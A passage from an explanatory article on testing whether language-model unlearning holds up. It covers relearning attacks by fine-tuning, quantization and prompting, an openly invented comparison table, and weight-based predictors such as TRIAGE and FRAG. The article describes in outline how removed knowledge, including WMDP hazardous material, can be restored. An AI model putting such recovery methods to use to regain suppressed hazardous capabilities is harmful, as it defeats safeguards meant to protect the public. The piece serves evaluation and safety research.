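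Unlearning methods that remove different amounts of knowledge are hard to compare by how much an attack restores, because a model that lost little knowledge can't regain much. Xiao and colleagues therefore save each model after every pass of unlearning and attack every saved version. They compare versions that had nearly the same accuracy before the attack on the facts they were meant to forget.

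### A report card for two methods

Suppose a developer wants to remove a subject from a model. The model correctly answers 64% of four-option questions about the subject and scores 58% on general knowledge. The developer tries two methods, A and B, and also has a reference model. An attacker fine-tunes on half of the forgotten facts, and the questions cover the other half. The fine-tuning rows give the average of three runs at the most damaging learning rate. All the figures are invented.

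| Test | Method A | Method B | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 57% | 55% | 58% |
| Forgotten facts, 16-bit | 27% | 34% | 28% |
| Forgotten facts, 4-bit | 30% | 35% | 28% |
| Forgotten facts, best prompt attack | 33% | 38% | 30% |
| Forgotten facts, 4 steps of fine-tuning | 41% | 36% | 29% |
| Forgotten facts, 16 steps | 55% | 39% | 31% |
| Forgotten facts, 64 steps | 60% | 44% | 32% |
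| Lowest and highest run at 64 steps | 58–61% | 39–50% | 31–33% |

On ordinary questions, A looks better because it has forgotten more and done less damage. But after a fixed 16 steps of training, A's recovered share is 76% (28 of the 37 points it lost), while B's is 17% (5 of 30). The reference model gained three points from the same training, so some of B's small rise may come from practice with the test rather than recovered knowledge.

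B's results vary a lot between runs after 64 steps, and an attacker can repeat the training and keep the best one, which is 50%, a recovered share of 53%. The results don't show that either method removed the knowledge from the weights, since both models score well above the reference model. For a hosted model that accepts only text, A is the better choice because the best prompt attack recovers less from it.

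Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in a real experiment, reported in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They unlearned TOFU authors from a three-billion-parameter Llama model, then fine-tuned it on retained data, forgotten data or both. The table gives extraction strength, where lower values mean less memory of the authors.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Retained data | Forgotten data | Both |
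|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 |
| Reference | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |

RMU started ahead of NPO, with almost the same utility, but was far worse than NPO after fine-tuning on both kinds of data. New learning from the fine-tuning data can't explain the jump in RMU's score, because the same training raised the reference model's score only to 0.082. An evaluator who fine-tuned only on forgotten data would still have ranked RMU first.

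### Checking the weights without an attack

A thorough search for attacks takes a lot of computing, so researchers have looked for signs in the weights that would predict the outcome. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, from September 2026, measures how unlearning changes the sensitivity of a model's weights to a text. It computes the Fisher information of each weight $\theta_i$ on a collection of texts $C$, with $L$ as the loss, then compares the original model with the unlearned one:

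$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2, \qquad \text{shift}(C) = \frac{\lVert F_{\text{original}}(C)-F_{\text{unlearned}}(C)\rVert}{\lVert F_{\text{original}}(C)\rVert}\times 100\%$$

TRIAGE calculates this shift for the forgotten material, for closely related material that the model should keep, and for general text. Ideally, only the first shift is large. In Llama-3.1-8B, RMU's shifts on WMDP were 7.05%, 6.04% and 0.24%, so it affected related biology and computing almost as much as the hazardous material. Gradient ascent shifted general text most, by 15.26%, which suggests that it damaged the whole model.

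The researchers compared these shifts with their relearning results for 11 unlearned versions of this one model. Relearning restored 27 percentage points of accuracy after RMU and 30 after Adaptive-RMU. Versions with larger shifts on forgotten material tended to regain more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This pattern is partly a result of the setup, because three methods had barely changed the model and so left almost nothing to regain.

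The researchers do not take a large shift as proof of lasting removal. It shows that the weights respond differently to the forgotten material, which could mean that the knowledge is gone, suppressed or stored in another way. RMU produced a large shift, but also a large recovery. The researchers also used only one attack setting, and the size of the shift depends on the model, with RMU producing almost none in Qwen3-32B.

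On TOFU and the MUSE news articles, most methods caused almost no shift, even where they worked. The researchers suggest that undoing a short fine-tuning run may need little change to the weights. This gives developers who want to remove knowledge learned in pretraining another reason not to rely on these two tests.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues propose a different predictor, which depends on where the changes fall. For a weight $W_{ij}$ that carries signals from input $j$, let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the strength of that input on forgotten and retained text. They define the weight's importance for each kind of text as

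$$\mathcal F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r}, \qquad \mathcal R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f}$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $D$ holds the squared changes that unlearning made to the weights, the predictor is

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(\mathcal F, D)-\cos(\mathcal R, D).$$

Unlearning should survive fine-tuning on retained text if it mainly changed weights that matter for the forgotten text and that retained text hardly uses. The idea is that fine-tuning can move a weight only if the training text activates its input. This protection weakens once the attacker also has forgotten text.

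Across 30 usable models, FRAG had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the rise after fine-tuning on both kinds of data, compared with −0.36 for plain distance from the original weights. But it separates the common methods poorly. In the three-billion-parameter model, RMU scored 0.007 and NPO 0.002, which would predict slightly less recovery with RMU, but far more knowledge returned with RMU than with NPO. Such measures can help evaluators decide which models to attack first, but they can't replace the attacks.

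### Released models and the objection from hosted services

Nearly all the evidence on recovery comes from experiments in which researchers applied unlearning to models themselves. It doesn't include developers' system cards or the International AI Safety Report 2026, so it doesn't show whether any company relies on unlearning in a released product or how the company tested the result. Those documents are the natural place to check. A useful entry in them would give the attacks, their budgets and the tested model's numerical precision along with the score.

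Barez and colleagues argue against treating unlearning as a complete safety solution. They consider simple measures useful for tracking progress but unsuitable where safety depends on the result. Their team includes researchers from the British and Singaporean AI safety institutes, but the paper is not an official position of either institute.

Tests that prune or retrain the model are too strict if a company keeps its weights private and claims only that users can't get the knowledge out. Its customers can't change the weights, so a failed test of this kind doesn't refute the claim.

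Fine-tuning tests are still worth running. In Che and colleagues' experiments, brief fine-tuning gave a conservative upper estimate of what prompts could recover. A company may also later offer fine-tuning, release the weights or have them stolen. Hossain and colleagues point out that a provider can intervene while customers fine-tune its model or repair the model afterwards, but can do neither once people have downloaded it.

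Hosted models can also fail much easier tests, such as Thaker and colleagues' paired questions.
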